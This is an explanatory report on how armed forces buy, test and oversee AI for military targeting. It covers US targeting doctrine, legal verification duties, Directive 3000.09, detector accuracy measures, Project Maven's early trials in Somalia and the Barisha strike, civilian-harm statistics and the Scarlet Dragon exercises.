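# How armed forces buy, test and field AI for targeting, and how people oversee it

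## How targets are chosen, and how military software is normally bought and tested

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking the result. Soldiers call the sequence of finding a target, striking it and assessing the damage the kill chain. For most of the twentieth century, staff did this work slowly with photographs, maps and card files. Since about 2017 armed forces have added artificial intelligence. Computer-vision models, called detectors, find and label vehicles or buildings in images, and other software merges reports from many sensors on one map. More recently, armed forces have added language models that summarise intelligence and propose options. The United States, Israel, Ukraine, Britain and NATO have all bought or built tools of this kind.

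Most of these tools are decision support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets and leave the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, as the US Department of Defense defines it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once someone has switched it on. (This report calls the department the Pentagon. It has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The two are closer in practice than their definitions suggest. If an officer approves hundreds of recommendations a day with no means of checking them, the software has in effect picked the targets. Whether the officer can check them depends largely on what the buyer asked for, what the testers measured and how old the records in the database are.

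### One building, from database to strike

*When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis in the online law and security journal Just Security, lists the six phases of targeting in US doctrine: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development and prioritisation, analysis of the weapons available, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. For a fixed target, such as a warehouse beside an airfield where an enemy may be storing missiles, most of the checks that could prevent a strike on a wrongly identified building take place in the second phase.

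The staff may learn of the warehouse when an analyst or a detector picks out unusual trucks in a satellite image. It may also have been on file for years in a store such as the Modernized Integrated Database, where the Defense Intelligence Agency and others keep records on foreign installations. Either way, analysts then *develop* the target by fixing its coordinates, describing its function, explaining how its loss would hurt the enemy, and gathering the evidence in a folder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have a 230-page manual of standards for this stage. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights the manual's warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

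The next step is *vetting*, a check of whether the intelligence is accurate and current. Officers ask, for example, whether this is the right building, whether it still holds missiles and when anyone last looked. Under doctrine, they are expected to review intelligence from all sources at this point and not simply accept the label already in a database. Outdated labels are a known problem. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a television documentary in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst described an internal rule that analysts revalidate developed targets every three to five years, and a large backlog of records that nobody had revalidated. A preliminary US inquiry reportedly traced the February 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to an out-of-date record.

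*Validation* separately checks whether the target is lawful and permitted under the rules and aims of the operation. Staff ask whether the warehouse counts as a military objective, whether it appears on a no-strike list, and whether destroying it serves the commander's plan. Validation takes the facts from vetting as given, so it does not catch mistakes in them. Just Security likewise argues that a legal review that starts from an outdated classification will not expose the error.

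Planners then estimate the harm to civilians. The published US method had five levels. Planners first checked whether any civilian building stood within reach of the blast, then refined the choice of weapon, fuse and angle of attack. At the last level, if risk remained, they estimated casualties from population figures for the building type and time of day. A military lawyer (a judge advocate) advises throughout, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. After the strike, analysts compare before-and-after images and recommend whether to strike again.

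| Step | Where software can enter | Who can stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Detection or database entry | A detector flags the building, or a platform imports an old record | The analyst who discards the alert or marks the record as stale |
| Development | A language model drafts the folder from intelligence reports | The analyst or the head of the targeting section |
| Vetting | A program compares the record with recent imagery | Any reviewer who disputes the evidence |
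| Validation | A program checks coordinates against no-strike lists | The staff who validate, by refusing to list the target |
| Estimate of civilian harm | A model calculates blast and likely occupancy | Planners who find the expected harm above the commander's limit |
| Legal advice | A search tool retrieves rules and past opinions | The lawyer can object; the commander decides |
| Approval | A platform ranks targets and proposes a weapon for each | The commander |
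| Strike | Software plans routes and guides the weapon | The crew or controller, while they can still abort |
| Assessment | A detector looks for damage | The commander, by withholding a second strike |

A mobile target, such as a missile launcher on a road, goes through the same checks in minutes, often in one conversation between an operator, a lawyer and a commander. The warehouse is easier because the staff may have weeks to check it. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more AI in designating targets, according to internal documents that Bloomberg saw and Amoussou (2026) described in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*.

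### The duty to verify

The law of war requires one of these checks. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are neither civilians nor civilian property. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security treats the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed.

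Under Article 52 of the same protocol, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The date of the evidence therefore matters, because a warehouse that held missiles in 2015 but holds furniture today is civilian. If an attacker is in doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school or a house, they must presume that it is civilian.

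How much checking is "feasible" depends on the situation. A platoon under fire may have only seconds and binoculars, while a headquarters planning a strike on a warehouse has satellites and time. Just Security argues that reasonably current data is the minimum for a fixed installation that the attacker can observe freely. The United States adds a standard of good faith, under which commanders have met the obligation if they reasonably believed, on the information then available, that the target was lawful. Disputes after a bad strike therefore tend to be about whether that belief was reasonable, which depends on how thoroughly the target was checked.

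AI could raise that standard or weaken it. Software that can compare every record on a target list with last month's imagery makes feasible a check that once needed too many analysts, so a force that owns such software has less excuse for skipping it. But Woodcock and Dorsey worry that if commanders come to regard a very high tempo as normal, they may read "feasible" as whatever fits within that tempo. This is only a forecast so far, but how commanders interpret the word is the right thing to watch.

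### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 2012. The current edition (2023) sets rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains the directive's three classes of weapon. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself. An operator-supervised one does the same while a person watches and can intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

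Developers must design all of these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and must test them under realistic conditions. Garamone (2023) reported for the department, in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that anyone who authorises or operates one must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. An autonomous weapon needs approval from a panel of senior officials before development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers and pointed out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has had an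 active role in armed drone operations.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", though people often think it does. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted of the 2012 edition that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The directive also does not define "appropriate". US diplomats told a United Nations meeting in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting.

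The directive covers weapon systems, which makes it hard to apply to advisory tools. If a detector on board an armed drone highlights vehicles for the operator, it is a function of a semi-autonomous weapon and the testing rules apply. If the same detector runs on a server at headquarters and adds entries to a target list, no weapon is involved until someone passes coordinates to a missile crew. The directive's idea of failure also fits this second case badly. Its central concern is the "unintended engagement", which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted from the 2012 text as damage to people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets". When a commander approves a mistaken recommendation, the missile hits the target the commander intended, so the strike doesn't fit that description.

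NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI at all. This claim is too strong for AI built into a weapon, but close to right for AI that fills a target list.

The Pentagon is revising the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave it 90 days to do so and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public as of early December 2026. Members of Congress have meanwhile proposed to close the gap by law. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of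 the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The Senate committee's version is more detailed and leaves the Pentagon less discretion, and its prospects were uncertain in July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for the more radical step of treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would have the advantage of focusing review on how targets are chosen rather than on the missile, but its scope would be hard to set. A modern headquarters runs dozens of programs that use or add to a target folder, and officials would have to decide which of them need the scrutiny that the Pentagon now reserves for autonomous weapons.

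### From requirement to fielding

The directive only partly covers advisory tools, so whether they are scrutinized depends mostly on the ordinary rules for buying and testing equipment.

In the traditional US process, a military service or command first writes a requirement, which describes what it cannot do now and what a new system must achieve, ideally in terms that a tester can measure. A procurement office then awards a contract under the government's general purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Company and government engineers run *developmental tests* to check whether the product meets its specification. Later, in *operational tests*, typical users try the system in realistic conditions. For major weapons programmes, federal law forbids full-rate production until the first round of operational testing is complete. A Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and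 Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational testing and reports to Congress. The Pentagon cut the office's staff sharply in 2025.

Developmental and operational tests of a targeting tool can produce very different results. In a developmental test, engineers measure the software alone by running the detector over a set of labelled images and counting its hits and misses. A good operational test would measure the people and the software together. An ordinary targeting cell would use the tool at three in the morning, with a patchy network, decoys on the ground and some false records planted in the database, and testers would count how many bad targets the cell approved.

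The traditional route can take many years, which is less suitable for software than for ships, so the Pentagon also has faster routes. An *other transaction agreement* for a prototype is a contract outside most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. It lets a command try a product from a company that has never sold to the government. If the company won the agreement in competition and completed the prototype successfully, the Pentagon can award it follow-on production without another competition. The trial is therefore unusually important, because users' approval of the prototype may be the main evidence for buying it at scale. The agreement does not by itself guarantee an independent operational test.

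The Pentagon set up the *software acquisition pathway* in 2020 as a way to run a whole programme. A short statement of needs replaces the long requirement document, and users agree to stay involved. Within a year of first receiving money, the programme must show that its software works for operational use, and it must release improvements at least once a year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for software in March 2025.

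There are good reasons to release software frequently. A requirement written five years before delivery is out of date by the time the software arrives, and users find faults that engineers did not think to look for. But frequent releases also make test results obsolete sooner, because a new version may contain a retrained model or a different threshold for raising an alert. Unless testers repeat the important measurements with each release, the force relies on results from an older version.

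Many tools eventually become a *program of record*, a formally approved programme with its own line in the defence budget. The deputy defence secretary wrote in a 2026 memo that this status brings "stable funding and resourcing" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). The status concerns how a tool is funded and managed, and does not certify that reviewers catch the tool's mistakes.

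There are still few rules specific to AI, though Congress and the White House have both ordered more. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon already uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI. The June 2026 presidential memorandum called for standard test methods within 120 days and also ordered that the newest commercial models be brought in faster. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well any of this works. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, complains that the public lacks even basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how effective and safe they are.

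### What a detector's score means

Test reports on detectors rely on a few measures that are easy to misread.

*Recall* is the share of real targets that the detector flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of other objects that it flags by mistake. *Precision* is the share of its alerts that are correct. A reviewer sees only the alerts, so precision determines how much of the reviewer's work is checking false alarms. Precision depends heavily on how rare real targets are.

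Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. A detector with 90% recall flags 90 of them and misses 10. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 other objects. That makes 585 alerts, of which 90 are right: a precision of about 15%. Yet the same detector has classified 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, and a salesman could truthfully call it 95% accurate. (A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.)

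In general, if *p* is the proportion of real targets, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With no change to the model, the detector's precision rises to 67% where 1,000 of the 10,000 objects are real targets, such as on a front line with many armoured vehicles, and falls below 2% where only 10 are real. To make half its alerts correct in the original example, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.9% without losing any recall. They can usually lower the rate by raising the confidence threshold for an alert, but the detector then misses more real targets.

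Human review corrects only some of the errors. If reviewers approve every real target they see and wrongly approve one false alert in ten, about 50 of the 140 objects they approve are mistakes. They also cannot identify the 10 targets that never appeared on the screen.

A detector's recall and false-positive rate change when the images differ from those in its training data, a problem known as *distribution shift*. Snow, smoke, a new camera or a new kind of truck can each cause it. Published scores of this kind also measure only whether the detector gave an object the right label. A model can correctly label a building without indicating whether soldiers or schoolchildren are inside.

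### What a reviewer needs

Official language on human control is common but imprecise. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares some of it. The United States refers to appropriate human judgment, Britain to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO to appropriate "judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how much time a reviewer gets or what the screen shows. Reviewers need information, time, competence and the authority to refuse if their oversight is to be more than a formality.

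In the warehouse example, an officer who sees only a red box, the label "missile storage" and a confidence of 92% can do little except agree. To have good grounds for disagreeing, the officer needs to see the image and its date, the age of the database record, and any report that contradicts the label. Woodcock and Dorsey observe that integrated platforms tend to hide this material, because a single display covers several layers of computation and leaves users unable to question where the data came from. They connect this to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

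Faster software most directly threatens the time people have to review each target. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Woodcock and Dorsey cite a Pentagon ambition of generating up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, fifty reviewers working in parallel would have three minutes for each target. That may be plenty for a tank in an open field, but it is far too little for a building whose use may have changed.

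Retired commanders tend to see the matter differently. Joseph Votel, a former head of US Central Command, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his staff used to leave much of the intelligence they collected unexamined because they had too few analysts. He favours AI in target selection for that reason. Both views can be right. Software that does an hour's sorting in a minute frees 59 minutes, and the commander decides whether to use them to check the same target or to approve more targets.

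Competent reviewers understand the detector's errors as well as how to operate it. Those who have never seen it fail, or who take 95% accuracy to mean that 95% of alerts are right, will trust it too much. An officer may have formal authority to reject a target but be discouraged from using it if a rejection needs a written justification and an approval needs one click, or if superiors count targets approved per day.

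Buyers can use the contract to require that the display show the dates of the newest image and the last revalidation beside every recommendation. In the test plan, they can have testers plant known false targets in an exercise, vary the time allowed for each decision, and record how many false targets reviewers catch and what happens to reviewers who reject a recommendation.

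## Project Maven's first detectors: trials in Somalia, Iraq and Syria

Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large effort to use modern AI in targeting, was fielded with very little testing. Most of what is public about its early years comes from one book, Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (2026). The programme's budget is classified, and freedom-of-information requests have been unsuccessful for years. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, relied on hundreds of interviews, many with people who built or championed the system. In a review titled *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) finds the book even-handed but notes that readers may wonder whether Manson sometimes got a curated view.

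### A pilot project for drone video

In the 2010s, US drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps intelligence officer at the Pentagon, proposed that software review the footage first. Kraus says one of Cukor's colleagues paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. In the demonstration, a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a particular kind of object came into view. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, was impressed enough to approve the project in April 2017, and wanted AI in real use by the end of the year.

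Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, credits Maven's later success to this narrow scope. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), argues that earlier attempts to automate imagery analysis had struggled for four decades, while Maven added one useful function to work that analysts were already doing. But Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects, Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, a book excerpt. People at the time said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. That description also made Maven look like an office tool for analysts, and the Pentagon's rules on testing weapons barely cover such tools.

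Cukor wanted Google to build both the detectors and the map that would display their detections. Google Cloud took the work after its sister teams DeepMind and Google Brain showed no interest. When Google's employees learned of the contract in 2018, they protested, and the company decided not to renew it. Palantir, a data analytics firm, built the map, which became the Maven Smart System. Kraus reports that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, although accounts often say that Google pulled out in 2018. Another company then maintained the algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work.

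### Somalia as a test site

The team met Work's deadline. In December 2017 it delivered detectors to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special operations forces were hunting the insurgent group al-Shabaab. Units in the Iraq and Syria campaigns received them the same month, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm.

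The choice of Somalia had little to do with technical suitability. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that the military services were resisting the project, that someone on the team knew a commander in Somalia, and that failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration work, described the country to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

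The operators at Baledogle soon disconnected the software, partly because the markers flickered. The early detectors judged each frame of video separately, so a truck could have a marker in one frame and none in the next. At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds a truck in 80% of frames will miss it in about six frames every second. The detectors were also, in Manson's words, "picking up everything". If a detector mistakes a rock for a person in 1% of frames, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false marker in any one second is 26%. (Errors in neighbouring frames tend to come together, so the real figure would be lower.) Engineers can hold back a marker until the software has detected the object in several frames in a row, but it may then never mark a person who runs briefly between two buildings.

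Maven sent a contractor who knew how drone analysts work and who in effect worked for the unit for free. With his or her help, the operators started using the detectors again and adjusted how detections appeared on screen. They discussed, for example, whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob. A blob is easier to notice, but it can cover an object on the person's shoulder that a reviewer needs to see to judge whether the person is armed.

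Opinion shifted during a live raid, when a detector picked out someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But Kraus reports that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time, and Manson called the technology "extremely shonky for years after that". It still spread, and by the end of 2018 more than 60 sites had it, including at least eight in Afghanistan.

Cukor always argued that putting AI on the battlefield before it was reliable was the only way to improve it and build users' trust. Baledogle gives this argument some support, because engineers in an office might never have learned that a solid marker hides a rifle. But published accounts don't mention anyone at Baledogle counting how many false detections the operators accepted or how many real objects the software missed, as a proper operational test would have done. Instead, the unit's improved opinion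 of the software served as the evidence. An early mistake could also harm Somali civilians, who had little hope of getting the US military to hear a complaint. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020 US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in the country.

### Labelling, training and retraining

To train a detector, people go through recorded images, draw a box around each object of interest and give it a class such as "person" or "truck". According to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*, the first training sets had 150,000 hand-labelled images by December 2017 and were expected to reach a million a month later. The training program repeatedly runs the model on the images, measures how far its boxes and classes are from the labels, and slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the difference. Engineers score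 the finished model on labelled images that they kept out of training, then send it to a unit. Users report its mistakes, labellers correct the labels on those images and add them to the training set, and engineers train a new version.

Maven's managers planned from the start to refine the algorithm while deploying it to more special operations teams, and later to extend it to bigger drones, satellites and radar, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Refining and deploying models has since become much faster. NGA's director said in May 2025 that a field system called GAMBLER lets a unit train a model for its own needs in hours or days instead of months (Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*).

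Labelling and testing can go wrong even when everyone works carefully. If a labeller overlooks a man under a tree, training treats him as background and pushes the model to ignore people who look like him. If the test images contain the same kind of oversight, the score won't reveal the problem, because missing those people counts as correct. Video adds another problem, since neighbouring frames are almost identical. If engineers split a clip's frames between the training and test sets, they are largely testing the model on pictures it has already learned. Keeping whole flights, or better still whole regions, out of training gives a more realistic score.

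User feedback is also skewed, because operators report the false markers they see but not the vehicles the model failed to mark. Retraining a model mainly on this feedback will therefore tend to reduce false alarms but not missed targets.

Pierson stresses the importance of negative examples, which are images of things that resemble a target but aren't one. For a missile launcher, these might be fuel tankers and cranes. Such images are scarce in military collections because nobody had a reason to gather them. Secrecy makes the shortage worse because agencies hold relevant images at different classification levels, and developers often can't get the data they need to retrain a model as the enemy adapts. Targeting also requires finer distinctions than general analysis. An analyst may only need to know that a vehicle is a tank, while a targeting officer may need to know whether it is a T-72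 or the newer T-90. Crews modify and disguise both, which makes them harder to tell apart.

The hardest limit is that a labeller usually can't tell from overhead imagery whether a truck's driver is a fighter or a farmer. If someone labels the truck "hostile" anyway, the model learns to reproduce that person's guess, or an old intelligence judgement, with a confidence score attached.

### When the pictures change

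A detector's accuracy is an average over a particular set of images. If a share *w* of the images show bad conditions, then

overall accuracy = *w* × (accuracy in bad conditions) + (1 − *w*) × (accuracy in good conditions).

A detector that is right 70% of the time in clear weather and 30% in bad weather would score 60% on a test in which a quarter of the images show bad weather. The same model would score 40% in a winter campaign in which three quarters of them do. This is the mild form of distribution shift, in which the mix of conditions changes but the training set included all of them. In the severe form, the detector meets something that was not in the training set, and its old scores can't be used to predict how well it will do.

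The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to a 2026 summary in Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data consisted largely of desert scenes.

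The numbers are hard to interpret because these summaries omit the number of images, the kinds of object, the time the analysts had, and whether people and software looked at the same pictures. It is also unclear what "correctly identified" means. If 60% is recall, the detector missed 40 of every 100 real objects, and a commander would keep human analysts searching. If it is precision, 40 of every 100 alerts were false, and a commander would give reviewers more time for each alert. The comparison also does not show that people should do the job alone, because the software can scan footage that no analyst would have opened.

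*Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Manson's book gives a similar figure for the first generation of Maven models, under 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions and at times under 10%. The two under-30% figures may come from different tests.

The shift was severe in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the US targeting cell in Europe had models that nobody had adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. According to Bateman and Manson, the cell's staff gathered more satellite images and pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, which engineers retrained overnight, partly on pictures of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv. The models improved enough for the Americans to start passing locations to Ukrainian forces. Shift can therefore often be corrected with new images, people to label them and engineers on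 call. But the correction comes after the first failures, which the staff in this case had the expertise to notice.

An experimental Air Force target recogniser failed in a more worrying way. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described it in a speech reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021). The program first performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right perhaps 25% of the time and yet "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and blamed the training data.

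The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so the drop can't be attributed to the angle alone, although people often cite the case as proof of its effect. Simpson gave no sample size. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test of an experimental system.

The gap between confidence and accuracy matters more than the 25% figure itself. A confidence score is *calibrated* if about 90 of every 100 alerts marked "90%" are correct. Engineers can check this on images like those in the training set, but the result doesn't carry over to unfamiliar images. A typical classifier divides its score among the classes it was trained on, so an image unlike anything in training can still produce a high score for one of them. Raising the alert threshold would have helped little here because the wrong answers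 also had high scores. A reviewer would have needed to know that the model hadn't been trained on images from that sensor.

These figures are out of date, as engineers have retrained the models many times and computer vision has improved enormously since 2021. But no accuracy rate for Maven's detectors from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the software as telling objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". In the 2025 keynote, Whitworth said that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, and that the best way to measure the year's progress was "how quickly you're running inference". Delays had fallen 80% in a year, but that is no evidence that the detectors can distinguish combatants from non-combatants.

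NGA has also begun to accredit models against common standards. It had approved two by May 2025, one of them in use in Maven, and a year later it invited companies to submit theirs to a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). If NGA published even rough error rates for the accredited models, by weather and terrain, users would learn far more than they do from the certificate.

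Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. His remark was informal and about a system other than Maven, but it suggests that newer detectors still struggle with camouflage.

### The Barisha strike

One night in October 2019, US special operations forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. A Maven detector flagged the men's vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of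 the Airwars investigation. The strike killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only with Manson's book, more than six years later.

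If the men were civilians, as Barakat says, the mistake came after the detection, when someone had to decide who was in the vehicle. The detector had found a real vehicle, as it was built to do, and any accuracy test would have scored that as correct. Public accounts don't cover how long the commander had to decide, what the screen showed or whether anyone looked at earlier footage of the road. The men might have died without Maven too, since a helicopter crew might have noticed the vehicle.

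The case shows a drawback of the feature that won over operators in Somalia, the detector's ability to find things that every human observer missed. No analyst has been following such an object, so if it is a vehicle, nobody can say where it came from or what its passengers were doing ten minutes earlier. The commander has to consider it with less background than usual, during a raid, when there is least time to find out more.

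The software's role in a strike can be hard to trace even after the military has announced it. In February 2024, US aircraft hit a series of targets in Iraq. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify threats, which Airwars calls the first public statement of this kind about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But Central Command later said that it "did not know" about the use of AI in those strikes, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

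Manson told Hendrix that some people expect such systems to improve accountability, because the software tags every piece of data and investigators can trace it. The Iraq case suggests that tags help little unless the command also records which detections led to which strike, and consults that record when someone dies.

### Counting civilian harm in Somalia

Since single cases are so hard to trace, Shabibi tried a broader comparison. Airwars has collected reports of US strikes in Somalia going back to 2007. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival in December 2017 with the two years after it, with the following results according to Bot Mutiny. (The deaths per strike follow from the other figures.)

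| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. Chance alone could easily produce the change in the last row. If the shares were close to 1 in 7 and 1 in 5, they represent about 9 strikes before and 31 after, and the difference of six percentage points has a standard error of more than five.

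The rules for strikes had also changed earlier in 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The "before" period also includes some months under the looser rules, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A month-by-month count would be more informative. If it showed that harm jumped when the rules changed and did not rise again after December, Maven would be an unlikely cause.

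December 2017 is also a poor starting date for measuring Maven's effect. The detectors arrived that month, but the operators at Baledogle then disconnected them. Some strikes in the "after" period must have taken place with the software off, and the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it.

Maven may still have contributed to the deaths, even though the number of strikes explains most of them. One of its aims was to find more targets faster. If it succeeded, some of the additional strikes happened because of Maven, and dividing deaths by the number of strikes removes that effect, which is the one critics worry about. The published data can't separate this possibility from the change in rules. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from the cases available.

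The underlying counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* notes that several foreign forces operate in Somalia, and that when the Somali government credits "international partners" with a strike, it may not mean the United States. Shabibi's two minimum figures total 104 deaths in four years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces have confirmed or whose reporting Airwars rates as fair. Shabibi's new analysis therefore seems to include weaker reports. US forces, however, have confirmed only five civilian deaths since 2007, which is hard to believe given the volume of local reporting.

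There is no evidence that Maven's arrival reduced civilian harm in Somalia, although supporters have confidently claimed such benefits. After a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Another told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Neither offered a comparison even as good as Shabibi's. Kraus considers it plausible that AI could save lives by spotting civilians whom people miss, but finds the net effect unclear.

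Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. In the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes, Palantir did not address the Somalia figures. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon, which holds the strike records that could settle the question.

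## The Scarlet Dragon exercises: one army corps tries out the Maven Smart System

After the early trials with drone video, the map that Palantir built to display Maven's detections had a longer and better documented trial in North Carolina. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters whose troops deploy abroad at short notice, has used the Maven Smart System (MSS) since 2020 in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the source of the much-quoted claim, based on these exercises, that about 20 people with MSS can match a targeting cell that relied on more than 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. The claim is about speed and staffing. It is much harder to tell from the published evidence whether the small cell also made as few mistakes.

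### From a yellow box to a fire order

MSS first puts data from many sources on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Useful sources include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports. Many sensors have their own data formats, so analysts used to switch between separate systems and sometimes collected printouts from terminals in different places.

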